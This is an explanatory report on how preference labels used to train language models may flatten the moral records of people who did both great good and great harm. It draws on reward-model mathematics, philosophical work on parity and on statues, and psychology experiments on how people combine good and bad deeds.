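# How preference data should record people who have done both great good and great harm

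## Preference labels and the people they judge

Preference data consists of recorded judgments about which outputs, acts or people are better. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the judgments concern everyday matters, such as which of two summaries is clearer or whether a reply was rude, but some concern people and what they did. When a user asks a chatbot who a certain general was, or whether a friend who lied behaved badly, the reply depends in part on which replies people marked as better during training. A short label can record the judgment fairly well when somebody did one good thing or one bad thing. It works less well for people who have done both great good and great harm, because "better" or "bad" describes only one side of what they did.

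### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The best-known way of using preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, a second model that predicts how good an answer is, usually as one number. Third, they have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Others use example answers or problems whose solutions a computer can check, but developers still rely on preference data for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule.

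Raters, whom papers also call annotators or labelers, supply the judgments. In the standard arrangement, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a rater sees a query and two candidate answers from a language model and picks one. This is a pairwise comparison. Some interfaces instead give the rater a scale, which may have five points running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which ruled out ties, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model. Other interfaces show one answer and offer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. This gives a binary label, which marks a single option as good or bad, and some training methods use only such labels.

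Lambert points out that a preference label records only that the rater found one answer better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four possible sources for the alternative: the same model, an earlier version of it, a deliberately adversarial generator and a stock of human-written text. The same label can therefore mean quite different things. If raters were comparing people, the data would record "better than a murderer" and "better than a saint" as the same kind of win.

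Some preference labels come from AI models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Lambert reports that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, and says that, as a rule of thumb, AI labels are more consistent but more biased than human ones. If so, a model that misjudges an unusual kind of person will tend to repeat the mistake across its labels, whereas human errors would partly cancel out.

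To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a hidden score, and the chance that one option beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B has the score *b*, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where e is the constant 2.718… Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.22, or about 82 percent. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82 percent, since adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give 50 percent, whatever the two options are like.

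Developers fit the reward model by finding scores that agree with the recorded choices. For each comparison, they compute a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model.

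This procedure doesn't determine what the score measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the raters were using, on the sample of answers they saw, and calls the formula only a "local approximation to a complex feedback process". Lambert similarly says that modelling preferences at best compresses something with many dimensions into a single number. How much information is lost depends on what the raters were judging, and a person with two very different sides is harder to capture in one number than a clumsy paragraph.

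### Direct verdicts and comparisons of answers

Verdicts on people can enter preference data in two ways. A rater may judge a described person directly, by saying whether someone acted wrongly or which of two people is better. Or the rater may judge which of two answers about a person is better.

Some machine learning datasets record direct verdicts on people. *Scruples* (2020) contains 32,766 real-life anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters blamed the other party in 54.4 percent of individual judgments, the person who posted in 29.8 percent, no one in 8.9 percent and everyone in 4.8 percent. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) lists *Scruples* as one of five sources for the 1.7 million judgments used to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations.

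These votes record "everyone was wrong" and "no one was wrong" as separate verdicts, a distinction that many later uses of the same forum dropped. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which covers 22,451 of the forum's posts from the second half of 2024, notes that earlier studies typically reduced the verdicts on a post to one binary label, taken from the majority or from the most popular comment. Its own dataset keeps the full distribution of verdicts.

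In all of this material, though, strangers judge somebody over a single episode. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, instead describe each person by two acts and ask which of two people is morally better. Their 160 profiles cover every combination of minor and extreme virtue and wrongdoing, so some of these people have done one extremely good thing and one extremely bad one. They gave 1,200 comparisons to each of ten language models and a 40-item questionnaire to human participants, 25 of whom gave valid responses to all the comparisons of interest. They were testing models and used none of the answers as training data, but a rater who answered the same question for a developer would produce an ordinary pairwise label.

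In chatbot training, raters usually compare answers. Suppose a user asks about a general who liberated a city and later had prisoners tortured. One answer covers both events, the other covers only the liberation, and the rater picks the fuller one. The label records which answer the rater preferred, not what the rater thought of the general. The rater may have chosen that answer for its completeness, tone or layout.

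Moral judgment still enters the preference data. If raters keep choosing answers that praise the general or leave out the torture, the model will learn to do the same. When the user asks for a verdict, such as "Was he a good man?", choosing an answer comes very close to judging him.

A direct verdict scores the person, so one number has to cover both the good and the harm. When raters compare answers, they score a text instead, and an answer that describes both the liberation and the torture in full can receive one high score. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of moderation and censorship, sorts descriptions of political figures by whether they present the person as having fought an international crime, committed it, both, or neither. Descriptions can keep "both" distinct from "neither", whereas a single score for the person could easily be the same for each.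 So evidence that direct verdicts lose information doesn't yet show that chatbots do.

### Mixed moral records

A person has a mixed moral record if they have done both great good and great wrong. Ordinary inconsistency, such as giving to charity and cheating at cards, does not count. This report uses "agent" as philosophers do, to mean the person who performs an act, not a language model that carries out tasks on its own.

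Paul Aussaresses (1918–2013) had such a record. During the Second World War he volunteered to parachute behind German lines in France and organised local resistance there, according to his obituary in The Irish Times, *Ruthless French general in Algerian War*. From late 1954 he served as an intelligence officer in Algeria, where France was fighting an independence movement. He described his actions there in the newspaper *Le Monde* in November 2000 and in a book the next year. The Paris Court of Appeal found that he acknowledged ordering and practising torture and claimed responsibility for many summary executions, according to the European Court of Human Rights judgment *Affaire Orban et autres c. France* (2009). An amnesty protected him from trial for these acts. In 2002 a court fined him €7,500 for complicity in publicly defending war crimes, and President Jacques Chirac stripped him of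 his rank and his Legion of Honour. His publishers later won a free-speech case in Strasbourg, to which Aussaresses was not a party, according to the court's press release on *Orban and Others v. France* (2009).

People who wrote about him emphasised very different things. The book's cover described him as a veteran of the Free French and a "living legend" of the special services. Within two weeks of its publication, Human Rights Watch asked the French government to open criminal proceedings against him (*France must investigate alleged war crimes*, 2001). A short article in the Japan Times, *French general torturer dies at 95* (2013), included both his reputation as a war hero and his own account of beatings, electric shocks and water torture. The official account also changed. In 2024 the French presidency recognised that soldiers under his command had killed Larbi Ben M'hidi, a founder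 of the independence movement, whose death the official version had linked to a suicide attempt (*Macron recognises French soldiers killed Algerian independence hero in 1957*).

The examples use four invented people because a real case would bring in politics and disputed facts. The *rescuer* hid sixty people from a death squad during a civil war and got them all across the border, but two years later, in command of a unit, ordered soldiers to shoot sixty unarmed villagers. The name "rescuer" is shorthand for the person who did both. The *neighbour* is ordinarily decent, drives an old man to his hospital appointments, and has done nothing worse than lose his temper. The *bystander* has done nothing notable, good or bad, and has never stood by while someone needed saving. The *thief* shoplifts and once took some money from a colleague's coat.

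### Flattening and distortion

Flattening means giving the same label or score to records that raters themselves can tell apart. If a rater has to score each person with one number and subtracts sixty deaths from sixty rescues, the rescuer gets zero. Zero is also a natural score for the bystander, though nobody who had read the two descriptions would confuse the two people. A binary label can produce a similar result, since a rater may well mark both the rescuer and the thief as bad. Researchers can check for flattening without training anything. They need the labels and more detailed judgments from the same raters, such as descriptions in their own words or separate scores for the good and the harm.

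Distortion is a gap between the verdict a model has learned and the one its raters would give if they could answer in full. It takes more work to establish than flattening because it requires a trained model as well as the raters' fuller answers. Flattening may cause distortion but does not always. If the rescuer and the thief are both labeled "bad", other labels in the data may still teach the model that one of them is far worse. Distortion can also occur without flattening, as when raters saw only the wartime half of a person's record and the model accurately learned their admiration for that person. In a chatbot, the gap would mostly appear in the model's wording. It might describe the rescuer as a "complex figure" when its raters would have named the rescue and the massacre.

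The questions are whether preference data, as developers now collect it, loses the detail in mixed moral records, whether that distorts what models learn about such people, and what kinds of label or reward would keep more of the record. "Answer in full" doesn't specify what a full answer looks like. One rater might weigh everything and give a single verdict on the rescuer's whole life, while another might judge the rescue and the massacre separately and deny that the two add up to an overall verdict.

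## Whether a person has one overall moral standing

A rater who refuses to add the rescue and the massacre together may be avoiding a difficult calculation, or may be right that the two can't be added. If every life has a moral total, and the rescuer's happens to equal the bystander's, then giving both the same score records the total correctly but omits how each person reached it. If lives have no moral totals, the score can't be accurate because there is no total for it to record.

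### Deeds, traits and virtues

A mixed moral record concerns what someone has done, while a mixed trait, the philosopher Christian Miller's term, concerns what someone is disposed to do. A person may also have both real virtues and real vices, such as courage and cruelty.

Drawing on decades of psychology experiments, Miller argues in *Moral Character* that most people are neither compassionate nor callous, and neither honest nor dishonest. Their dispositions lead them to help, or to tell the truth, in some conditions and not in others. Under pressure from an authority figure, many people will do what they believe could kill an innocent stranger. Many will walk around someone's dropped papers rather than help pick them up. Yet many who are alone and hear an obvious emergency in the next room go to help, and empathy leads people to help a friend for the friend's own sake. Choice's review of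 *Moral Character* (2014) describes how people whom experimenters made feel guilty, for instance about breaking a camera, became more inclined to help a stranger who was dropping candy without noticing. Miller reasons that a compassionate person would help reliably when helping is easy, out of concern for the other person, and without needing guilt or a good mood as a prompt. Most people do not meet that standard, though they are not cruel either.

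A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this is the wrong test. The reviewer imagines Maria, who runs a homeless shelter because she cares about the people in it, but who rarely does small favours for strangers. She still seems compassionate, and the experiments barely cover the parts of life where she shows it. The objection is stronger for the rescuer, because hiding sixty people from a death squad is so unlike picking up papers that these experiments reveal little about why the rescuer did it.

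Other critics complain that mixed traits explain little. Psychologists have found that guilt makes people more helpful and that passive onlookers make them less so, and saying that people have a "mixed helping trait" seems only to name these findings. Miller answers that someone who understands a person's character well can predict their good and bad moments. In a second review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, of a later book by Miller, the reviewer doubts this because so many things affect helping, including noise, temperature and the smell of baking, that a description detailed enough to be accurate covers too few situations to be much use. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* argues that the evidence goes against one of the theory's main predictions, and that people's everyday judgments of each other's character converge on real psychological features.

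The rescuer's record is consistent with several kinds of character. It could come from a mixed trait that one situation brought out and another suppressed, from courage combined with cruelty, or from compassion that never extended beyond the rescuer's own side. If Miller is right, the neighbour almost certainly has mixed traits too, though nobody would call the neighbour's record mixed. So evidence that most people have mixed characters is not evidence that many people have records like the rescuer's. A verdict on "the whole person" might therefore concern either the character or the record.

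### The ledger argument

The case for a single standing based on the record resembles bookkeeping:

1. Each deed has a moral value, positive if it is good and negative if it is wrong.
2. All these values lie on one scale, so anyone who knows them can compare them and add them up.
3. A person's moral standing is the total.

It follows that everyone has exactly one standing, and that of any two people either one is better or they are equal.

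Philosophers also use the image of a ledger more narrowly, to describe moral responsibility. Cuypers contrasts this ledger conception with one derived from P. F. Strawson, on which responsibility depends on whether reactions such as resentment and indignation are appropriate. Someone could accept either as an account of responsibility for a particular deed without thinking that a person's deeds add up to one overall moral standing.

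Each deed plausibly has its own value. Silverstein (2006), answering a reader's question about atonement, says that a good deed can offset the mark of a bad one without making the moral worth of either depend on the other. The massacre did not make the rescue worth less, and the sixty people who crossed the border had just as much reason to be grateful. But a deed's value depends on more than the number of lives involved. Hiding people for money is less admirable than hiding them at the risk of one's own life, and many people think killing someone is worse than saving someone is good. On that view, the rescuer's two deeds do not cancel out.

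If the rescue is worth +60 and the massacre −120, the total is −60 whether the rescue counts as one deed or as sixty deeds worth +1 each. The average, however, is −30 if the rescue is one deed and about −1 if it is sixty. Since there is no agreed rule for where one deed ends and the next begins, the ledger needs to add the values rather than average them.

Adding also has the awkward result that, if each of the thief's thefts is worth −0.01, 12,000 of them equal the massacre. Some people will say that no amount of shoplifting could be as bad as shooting sixty villagers. The philosopher James Griffin used the term "trumping" for a related pattern, in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that such patterns are compatible with measuring both values on one scale. A bookkeeper could make each further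 theft count for less, so that the thefts never add up to −120. But then deeds would no longer have values of their own, because the value of a theft would depend on how many came before it.

### The small-improvement argument

A more general objection to the shared scale starts from choices between careers. Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and gives it a general form. Applied to moral standing, it compares the rescuer and the bystander with an "improved rescuer", who has the same record except that sixty-one people got across the border instead of sixty.

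1. The rescuer is neither better nor worse than the bystander.
2. The improved rescuer is better than the rescuer.
3. The improved rescuer is not better than the bystander.
4. So the rescuer and the bystander are not equal either.

The last step follows because anyone better than the rescuer would also be better than the rescuer's equals. If the rescuer and the bystander were equal, the improved rescuer would have to be better than the bystander, which contradicts step 3. Numerical scores cannot fit this pattern, because two scores are either equal or unequal, and if they are equal, raising one puts it above the other. Anyone who accepts the first three steps must therefore give up the shared scale.

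Many readers will reject step 1 because they think someone who ordered a massacre is plainly worse than a bystander who harmed nobody. Chang has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. Imagine a long row of people who all ordered the same massacre. Before that, the first saved nobody, the second saved one person, the third saved two, and so on into the millions. The first is worse than the bystander. Suppose that someone far along the row is better than the bystander, and that saving one or two more lives can never take a person from worse to better. Then someone in the row must be neither better nor worse than the bystander. That person can't be the bystander's equal, because saving one more life would then make them better and saving one fewer would make them worse, so a difference of two lives would take a person from worse to better, which contradicts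 the assumption.

This argument works only if some number of rescues could outweigh a massacre. Chang accepts that in some comparisons no amount may be enough, though she thinks such cases are hard to find. A person who holds that no number of rescues is enough can reject the argument about the rescuer, but must then say that someone who shot sixty people and saved a million is still worse than someone who did nothing notable.

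Another reply is that the rescuer has an exact place on the scale, but we don't know what it is. Chang offers two cases against this. A person who tastes a coffee and a tea and finds that neither tastes better has nothing further to find out. Members of a hiring committee who have studied everything two philosophers have written may have positive grounds, not just a lack of evidence, for thinking that neither shows more talent. The coffee case doesn't help much here, because nobody has the authority over somebody else's moral standing that they have over their own tastes. The committee is a closer match, because we could know every fact about the rescuer, including the motives, and still hesitate. But a person who knows all the facts may still be ignorant about morality, so the reply could still be right.

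John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. "Better person than" may have borderline cases too. If so, it is neither true nor false that the rescuer is better than the bystander, steps 1 and 3 are not strictly true, and the argument fails to show that the two are not equal. This reply is attractive partly because everybody already accepts that words can be vague. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for real failures of comparison. His argument depends on a principle to which several philosophers have produced counterexamples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

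Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows the two items to be incomparable. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, but the same reasoning applies to the rescuer. If we reduce the number of people the rescuer saved, one at a time, we eventually reach a commander who shot sixty villagers and saved nobody. This commander is plainly worse than the bystander, so the two are comparable. If a small change in a single respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, then everyone in the series, including the rescuer, is comparable with the bystander. Since "better", "worse" and "equal" have been ruled out, Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

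Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable with". It resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although a single grain is not a heap. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity without relying on the series. On his definition, two things are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. One person could then rank the rescuer above the bystander and another could do the reverse without either making a mistake. If the two were equal, both rankings would be wrong, since each person ought to be indifferent.

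Vagueness seems the hardest of these replies to rule out, because both of Chang's arguments proceed by small steps, as the puzzle of the heap does. But it does little to support the ledger. If it is indeterminate whether the rescuer is better than the bystander, exact scores would be more precise than the facts, just as they would be if the two were on a par or could not be compared. A defender of exact scores has to say that the right score exists but is unknown, or that the comparison was never close.

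### Different questions about the same person

Chang holds that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, and "overall" may stand for no more than a list of respects. With people, the respects often correspond to practical questions. A family hiding from a death squad would have good reason to trust the rescuer and no particular reason to trust the bystander. A prisoner would much rather be held by the bystander. The rescuer deserves blame for the massacre, and having saved other people two years earlier does not excuse it. A judge might consider the rescue when choosing a sentence, but not when deciding guilt. The rescuer ranks clearly above the bystander on some of these questions and clearly below on others.

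The right answer may also depend on who is judging. Stemplowska (2022), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls?*, imagines a drunk driver who killed a child, served his sentence, regrets what he did and is now a good father. The child's mother is free to see him only as the man who killed her child. Strangers normally owe him a fairer assessment that includes the rest of his life. By the same reasoning, a survivor from the village and a family the rescuer got across the border could agree on every fact and still reasonably focus on different deeds.

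The ledger's total may answer the question "How good is this person overall?", as a defender of the ledger can argue, but it would not answer the other questions about that person. Whether to trust the rescuer with prisoners depends on what the rescuer would do with them. A score of −60 doesn't show this, since someone who had spent decades cheating customers could have the same score. How people actually combine deeds when asked for an overall verdict is a question for psychology.

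### Statues and medals

The debate over statues shows how far a decision about honouring someone can depart from a total of the good and harm they did. Helen Frowe, in *The Duty to Remove Statues of Wrongdoers*, argues that a state has a duty to remove public statues of anyone who committed serious rights violations, such as killing, enslaving or torturing people. She says public statues honour people and do not merely record their importance, which is why Britain has no statues of Hitler. In her view, states owe it to victims to condemn serious wrongs and to repudiate those in which the state took part, and a state can't do that sincerely while honouring the person responsible. Other considerations can override the duty, for example if removing a statue would set off a violent riot.

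Frowe argues that a state's duty to condemn serious wrongs remains even when the wrongdoer also did great good. She assumes for the sake of argument that Churchill was responsible for serious wrongs in the bombing of Dresden and the Bengal famine of 1943, and concludes that his statues should go even though he helped defeat the Nazis. In her view, the state is weighing its duty to condemn those wrongs against the good of having a statue, which she thinks is small, rather than weighing the wrongs against the defeat of the Nazis. It could thank Churchill with another kind of memorial, as the Buxton Memorial Fountain marks the abolition of slavery without honouring one abolitionist as a person. She would also let an author exposed as a child abuser keep a book prize, because the prize honours the book, but would remove the author's statue from the library.

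Frowe calls serious rights violations "defining wrongs" and says they typically negate a person's good deeds. Her argument would hold with a weaker claim. If people can still owe Churchill gratitude, his good deeds have kept their worth, and he has lost his claim to one kind of honour. The argument also doesn't settle the rescuer's case. It concerns people like Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves during the same years as his achievements, and it leaves open what to do about wrongdoers who reform. In a footnote, Frowe says the answer for them will probably also cover people who do good first and wrong later, as the rescuer did.

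Agule replies in *Our Statues of Wrongdoers* that we have no general duty to condemn serious wrongs. There have been too many for anyone to condemn them all, and a child whose father wronged her mother need not condemn him. Agule distinguishes judging that something deserves condemnation from condemning it. A teacher can honour a student's second essay and still judge that plagiarising the first was wrong. Whether a community should condemn someone depends partly on its connection to the wrong.

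Agule compares two statues in New Jersey. Walt Whitman opposed slavery and volunteered in hospitals for Union soldiers, but he held vicious racial prejudices, and Rutgers University–Camden moved his statue from its prominent place in 2022. A statue of George Floyd, whose killing by police set off worldwide protests, sits outside Newark's City Hall. Floyd had taken part in an armed home robbery in 2007. The robbery arguably violated people's rights more seriously than Whitman's opinions did, but the case against Whitman's statue seems stronger to Agule because a university that serves many minority students has special reason to disavow his racism. Ranking the two men's records would not explain this difference between the statues.

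*Must Gandhi fall too?*, a reply to Frowe, does something like weighing a person's good deeds against their wrongs. It proposes removing a statue only if the statue causes harm and the wrong is a key feature of the person's moral record. On this view, Edward Colston's statue in Bristol meets both conditions, since the slave trade paid for his philanthropy. Gandhi's can stay, with a plaque, because the good he did outweighs his racist remarks about Africans. But Gandhi is an easy case, because racist remarks are not obviously the kind of rights violation Frowe has in mind. A harder test would be a person with Gandhi's achievements who had also ordered a massacre.

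Statues can also be objectionable for reasons other than their subject's morals. Lim (2025), in *Commemorative Artefactual Speech*, lists several such reasons, including a lack of authority to put the statue up, unfair exclusion and poor aesthetic quality. Removing a statue therefore doesn't always imply a moral judgment of the person.

Frowe points out that sports authorities take medals away from athletes who cheated, since the achievement was not really theirs. That can't explain why Paul Aussaresses lost his Legion of Honour, because nothing he admitted about Algeria suggested that he had not parachuted behind German lines. The withdrawal makes more sense if the decoration honoured the man, as Frowe thinks statues do, and not only something he had done. The amnesty, the fine and the loss of the decoration each settled a different question about him, and nobody could have worked out all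 three from a single score for his life.

### Judging the dead

Some people object to verdicts like Frowe's because they think the dead should be judged only by the standards of their own time. One difficulty is deciding whose standards those were. Areo's *Beware a World of Marble Trumps* (2020), an opinion article against removing statues, describes the British prime minister William Gladstone, who equivocated on slavery and was prejudiced against Jews. Gladstone also told Victorian audiences that life in the hill villages of Afghanistan was as sacred to God as their own. People who condemn imperial violence today apply a standard that some Victorians held.

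In *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)*, a historian of the ancient world argues that historians may use past or present standards as long as they make clear which. The Roman dictator Sulla does badly by several standards. Romans mostly thought poorly of him, and he failed in his own aim of restoring the Roman state in a lasting way. Whether to admire him is a separate question, and the answer depends on the reader's values. The post adds that people who insist on period standards often turn out to approve of the conquest or slavery in question. That may be true of many, but it doesn't answer those who sincerely think it unfair to blame people for sharing the beliefs around them.

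Frowe answers them by separating blame from condemnation. A slaveowner who sincerely believed that slavery was good for the enslaved may deserve less blame than one who didn't care. The people he enslaved suffered the same degradation either way, and the state owes its condemnation to them. If that is right, the same act can warrant mild blame and severe condemnation, and a ledger with one entry per deed can record only one of them.

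## How people combine good and bad deeds

A rater who has to give one overall verdict on the rescuer must combine several deeds into a single answer, whether or not the rescuer has a moral total for it to match. Psychologists study how people do this by describing someone's deeds or traits to participants, collecting ratings, and checking which rule for combining them best predicts the ratings.

### Adding, averaging and ceilings

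Suppose a rater scores deeds from −10 to +10 and gives the rescue +8 and the massacre −10. These scores and the weights below are illustrative. If the rater adds the scores, the total is −2. A second rescue scored +8 would raise the total to +6, and further rescues could raise it without limit.

Averaging works differently. In a theory that the psychologist Norman Anderson developed in the 1960s, each deed has a value, *s*, and a weight, *w*, for how much it counts. The rater also has an initial impression, the opinion they would hold of someone they knew nothing about, with its own value and weight (*s*₀ and *w*₀):

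score = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

If the initial impression is 0 and every weight is 1, the rescuer gets (0 + 8 − 10)/3, or about −0.7. The bystander has no notable deeds and keeps the initial 0, so their scores differ by less than one point on a 20-point scale.

*Distributional Theories of Impression Formation* (Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum, 1992) describes how people usually like someone with two good traits better than someone with one. If the traits are equally good, a simple average would be the same for both people. The initial impression is meant to explain the difference, because it is neutral and counts for less when there is a second trait.

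Averaging can lower a person's score when the rater learns of another good deed. If the average includes a neutral starting impression of 0, a hero known only for a rescue worth +8 scores 4, then falls to 3 when the rater learns that the hero also drove an old man to hospital, a deed worth +1. Adding would have raised the score. The average also depends on whether the rescue counts as one deed or sixty, which is why the ledger has to use sums.

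Some raters may average the deeds but give some more weight than others. If a rater counts the massacre ten times as much as a rescue because it is bad, the rescuer scores about −7.7. If a rater gives deeds more weight for being extreme, the rescue gains weight too. The rescuer then scores only −1.9 if each deed's weight equals the size of its score. A rater may also cap a person's score based on their worst deed, so that nobody who ordered a massacre can score above −5.

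The table shows the scores of someone who ordered the massacre and carried out different numbers of rescues, each the size of the rescuer's.

| Rescues | Adding | Plain average | Average with the massacre weighted tenfold | Weighted average with a ceiling of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −5.0 | −9.1 | −9.1 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.7 | −7.7 | −7.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 4.3 | −3.8 | −5.0 |
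| 13 | 94 | 6.3 | 0.2 | −5.0 |
| 100 | 790 | 7.7 | 6.3 | −5.0 |

### Whether enough good deeds can redeem anyone

The weighted average turns positive at the thirteenth rescue, when the rescues' total of 13 × 8 = 104 first exceeds the massacre's 10 × 10 = 100. A heavier weight only delays this. If the massacre counted a thousand times as much as a rescue, the score would turn positive at the 1,251st. As long as the weights stay fixed, enough rescues will make anybody's score positive, and with still more the score approaches 8 and the massacre hardly affects it.

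A ceiling prevents this, and so can a rule that counts each further good deed for less. If the first rescue counted for 8 and each later one for half as much as the one before, even an endless series would add up to no more than 2 × 8 = 16, far short of 100.

Riskey and Birnbaum tested whether good deeds compensate for bad ones in a 1974 article subtitled "Two rights don't make up for a wrong". Mellers and colleagues, who include Birnbaum, later summarized the result: people rate someone who has done a very bad deed as immoral even if that person has also done "a number of very moral deeds". Johnson and Ahn, in *Principles of moral accounting* (2021), cite the same article for the claim that a reputation takes many good deeds to recover, "if ever". Neither description shows whether a very bad deed puts a ceiling on the rating or has a heavy fixed weight that enough good deeds could offset,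 because the number of good deeds may have been too small. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to keep adding good deeds and see whether the ratings level off below neutral.

Some evidence suggests that many people don't apply an absolute ceiling. Researchers asked a few hundred introductory psychology students how many lives someone would have to save, each on a separate occasion and at the risk of their own life, to be forgiven for one murder. The median answer was 25, so at least half the students thought that some number would be enough. At that rate, forgiveness for the massacre would take 1,500 such rescues. But people may well not increase the number in proportion to the deaths, and someone can forgive a murderer without thinking them a good person.

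### Why bad deeds count for more

Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, tested whether people combine deeds by adding or averaging with fixed weights. Under either rule, replacing one deed in a pair with a worse one should lower the rating by the same amount whatever the other deed is. At the University of California, Los Angeles, 81 students rated sixteen kinds of misbehaviour one at a time, from keeping a dime found in a telephone booth to poisoning a neighbour's dog. Another 100 students rated 25 pairs of deeds, and 38 more rated 64 pairs.

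The averaging formula predicted the ratings well, with correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95, but its errors followed a pattern. Changing one deed in a pair affected the rating much less when the other deed was serious than when it was mild. The ratings of 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern, so it was not due to a few unusual people. It also remained when Birnbaum left out the pairs containing either of the two worst deeds, so it did not come from students running out of room at the bad end of the scale. The formula fitted the ratings better when he let the combined score fall further below the average as the gap between the two deeds grew.

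All sixteen deeds in the experiment were bad, so it showed only that a worse deed outweighs a milder one. If people weigh good deeds the way they weigh mildly bad ones, a rescue would have little effect on how they judge someone who also committed a massacre. But that is an extrapolation from pairs such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a dog.

Birnbaum considered several reasons why worse deeds might weigh more. They may call for action, such as punishment. They may be rarer and so more informative. Raters may also be surer what they imply. Mellers and colleagues developed this last idea by asking participants to imagine 100 people who fitted a description and say how many they would like or dislike, and how strongly. Answers varied less for unfavourable words than for favourable ones. For example, nearly everyone dislikes a cruel person, but an intelligent person may or may not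 be likeable.

In their model, a trait's weight is 1 divided by its standard deviation, a measure of that spread. Suppose a bad trait has an average of −6 and a standard deviation of 1, and a good trait has an average of +6 and a standard deviation of 3. The good trait gets a third of the bad one's weight, so the combination scores (−6 + 2)/(1 + 1/3) = −3. If people weigh deeds in the same way, they could like a person with two neutral traits more than one with a good and a bad trait, and so prefer the bystander to the rescuer. Because the weights are fixed, though, enough good traits could still make up for a bad one.

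Psychologists call this extra weight on bad information negativity bias, and it doesn't appear everywhere. *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, by Justin Landy and Alexander Perry and published by the Cognitive Science Society, reports five studies with a total of 720 participants, including undergraduates, online workers and members of the public. Their overall judgments of character looked like unweighted averages. Participants treated honesty, helpfulness, compassion, loyalty and responsibility as the most important moral traits, and they didn't think someone could have too much of a moral trait.

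Two years later, in *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments*, Landy and Adriazola (2026) proposed a different rule based on their reading of the literature: people average all the information they have but give more weight to the negative part. They say the supporting research is limited. The two conclusions may be compatible, since Landy and Perry's participants read about how often someone showed ordinary moral traits. Learning that a colleague is seldom helpful differs from learning that he ordered a massacre.

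Studies of how opinions of people change also disagree. Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien found that people need more evidence to decide that someone has become morally better than to decide that someone has become worse, according to Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*. Siegel and colleagues found that judgments of vice were easier to change than judgments of virtue, according to *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions* (Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, 2022). So a bad deed can weigh heavily in how people judge someone, and that judgment can still change later.

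### Making up for a harm

Johnson and Ahn tested mixtures of good and bad deeds most directly. They wrote ten short scenarios in which someone does harm and may also do a comparable amount of good. In one, Riley uses about five pounds of plastic in a week and then gives an ocean clean-up project $9, enough to remove the same amount. In another, someone drops two pounds of litter and later volunteers to pick up two pounds.

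They recruited about 100 participants for each of their first three experiments and 150 for the fourth through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, the researchers excluded the 12 to 18 people who failed memory checks. The rest rated how much blame or praise the person deserved overall, on a scale from −5 (very much blamed) to 5 (very much praised).

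The ratings followed four patterns, which Johnson and Ahn call partial offsetting, diminishing sensitivity, temporal asymmetry and act congruency. Partial offsetting means that an equal good deed removes some of the blame but not all. The effect was large, with a size of about 1.07, so the average reduction in blame was slightly larger than its standard deviation across participants. The average rating stayed below zero even though the world contained no more litter or plastic than before.

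Diminishing sensitivity means that each additional amount of good improves ratings less. In some versions of the second experiment, the person did twice as much good as harm, for instance by picking up four pounds of litter after dropping two. Ratings were better than when the good only equaled the harm, but the effect size was just 0.25 and the difference was not reliable across the ten scenarios. The 1.07 and 0.25 figures come from different participants and slightly different procedures, so their ratio is only approximate. Still, the second gain was clearly smaller than the first, whereas the two would be equal if people simply added up good and harm.

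Raters who separately score the rescuer who got sixty people across the border and the improved rescuer who got sixty-one may give both the same score without thinking them equal. Johnson and Ahn note that people who evaluate dictionaries one at a time pay little attention to whether they contain 10,000 or 20,000 words, but rely heavily on the number when the dictionaries are side by side.

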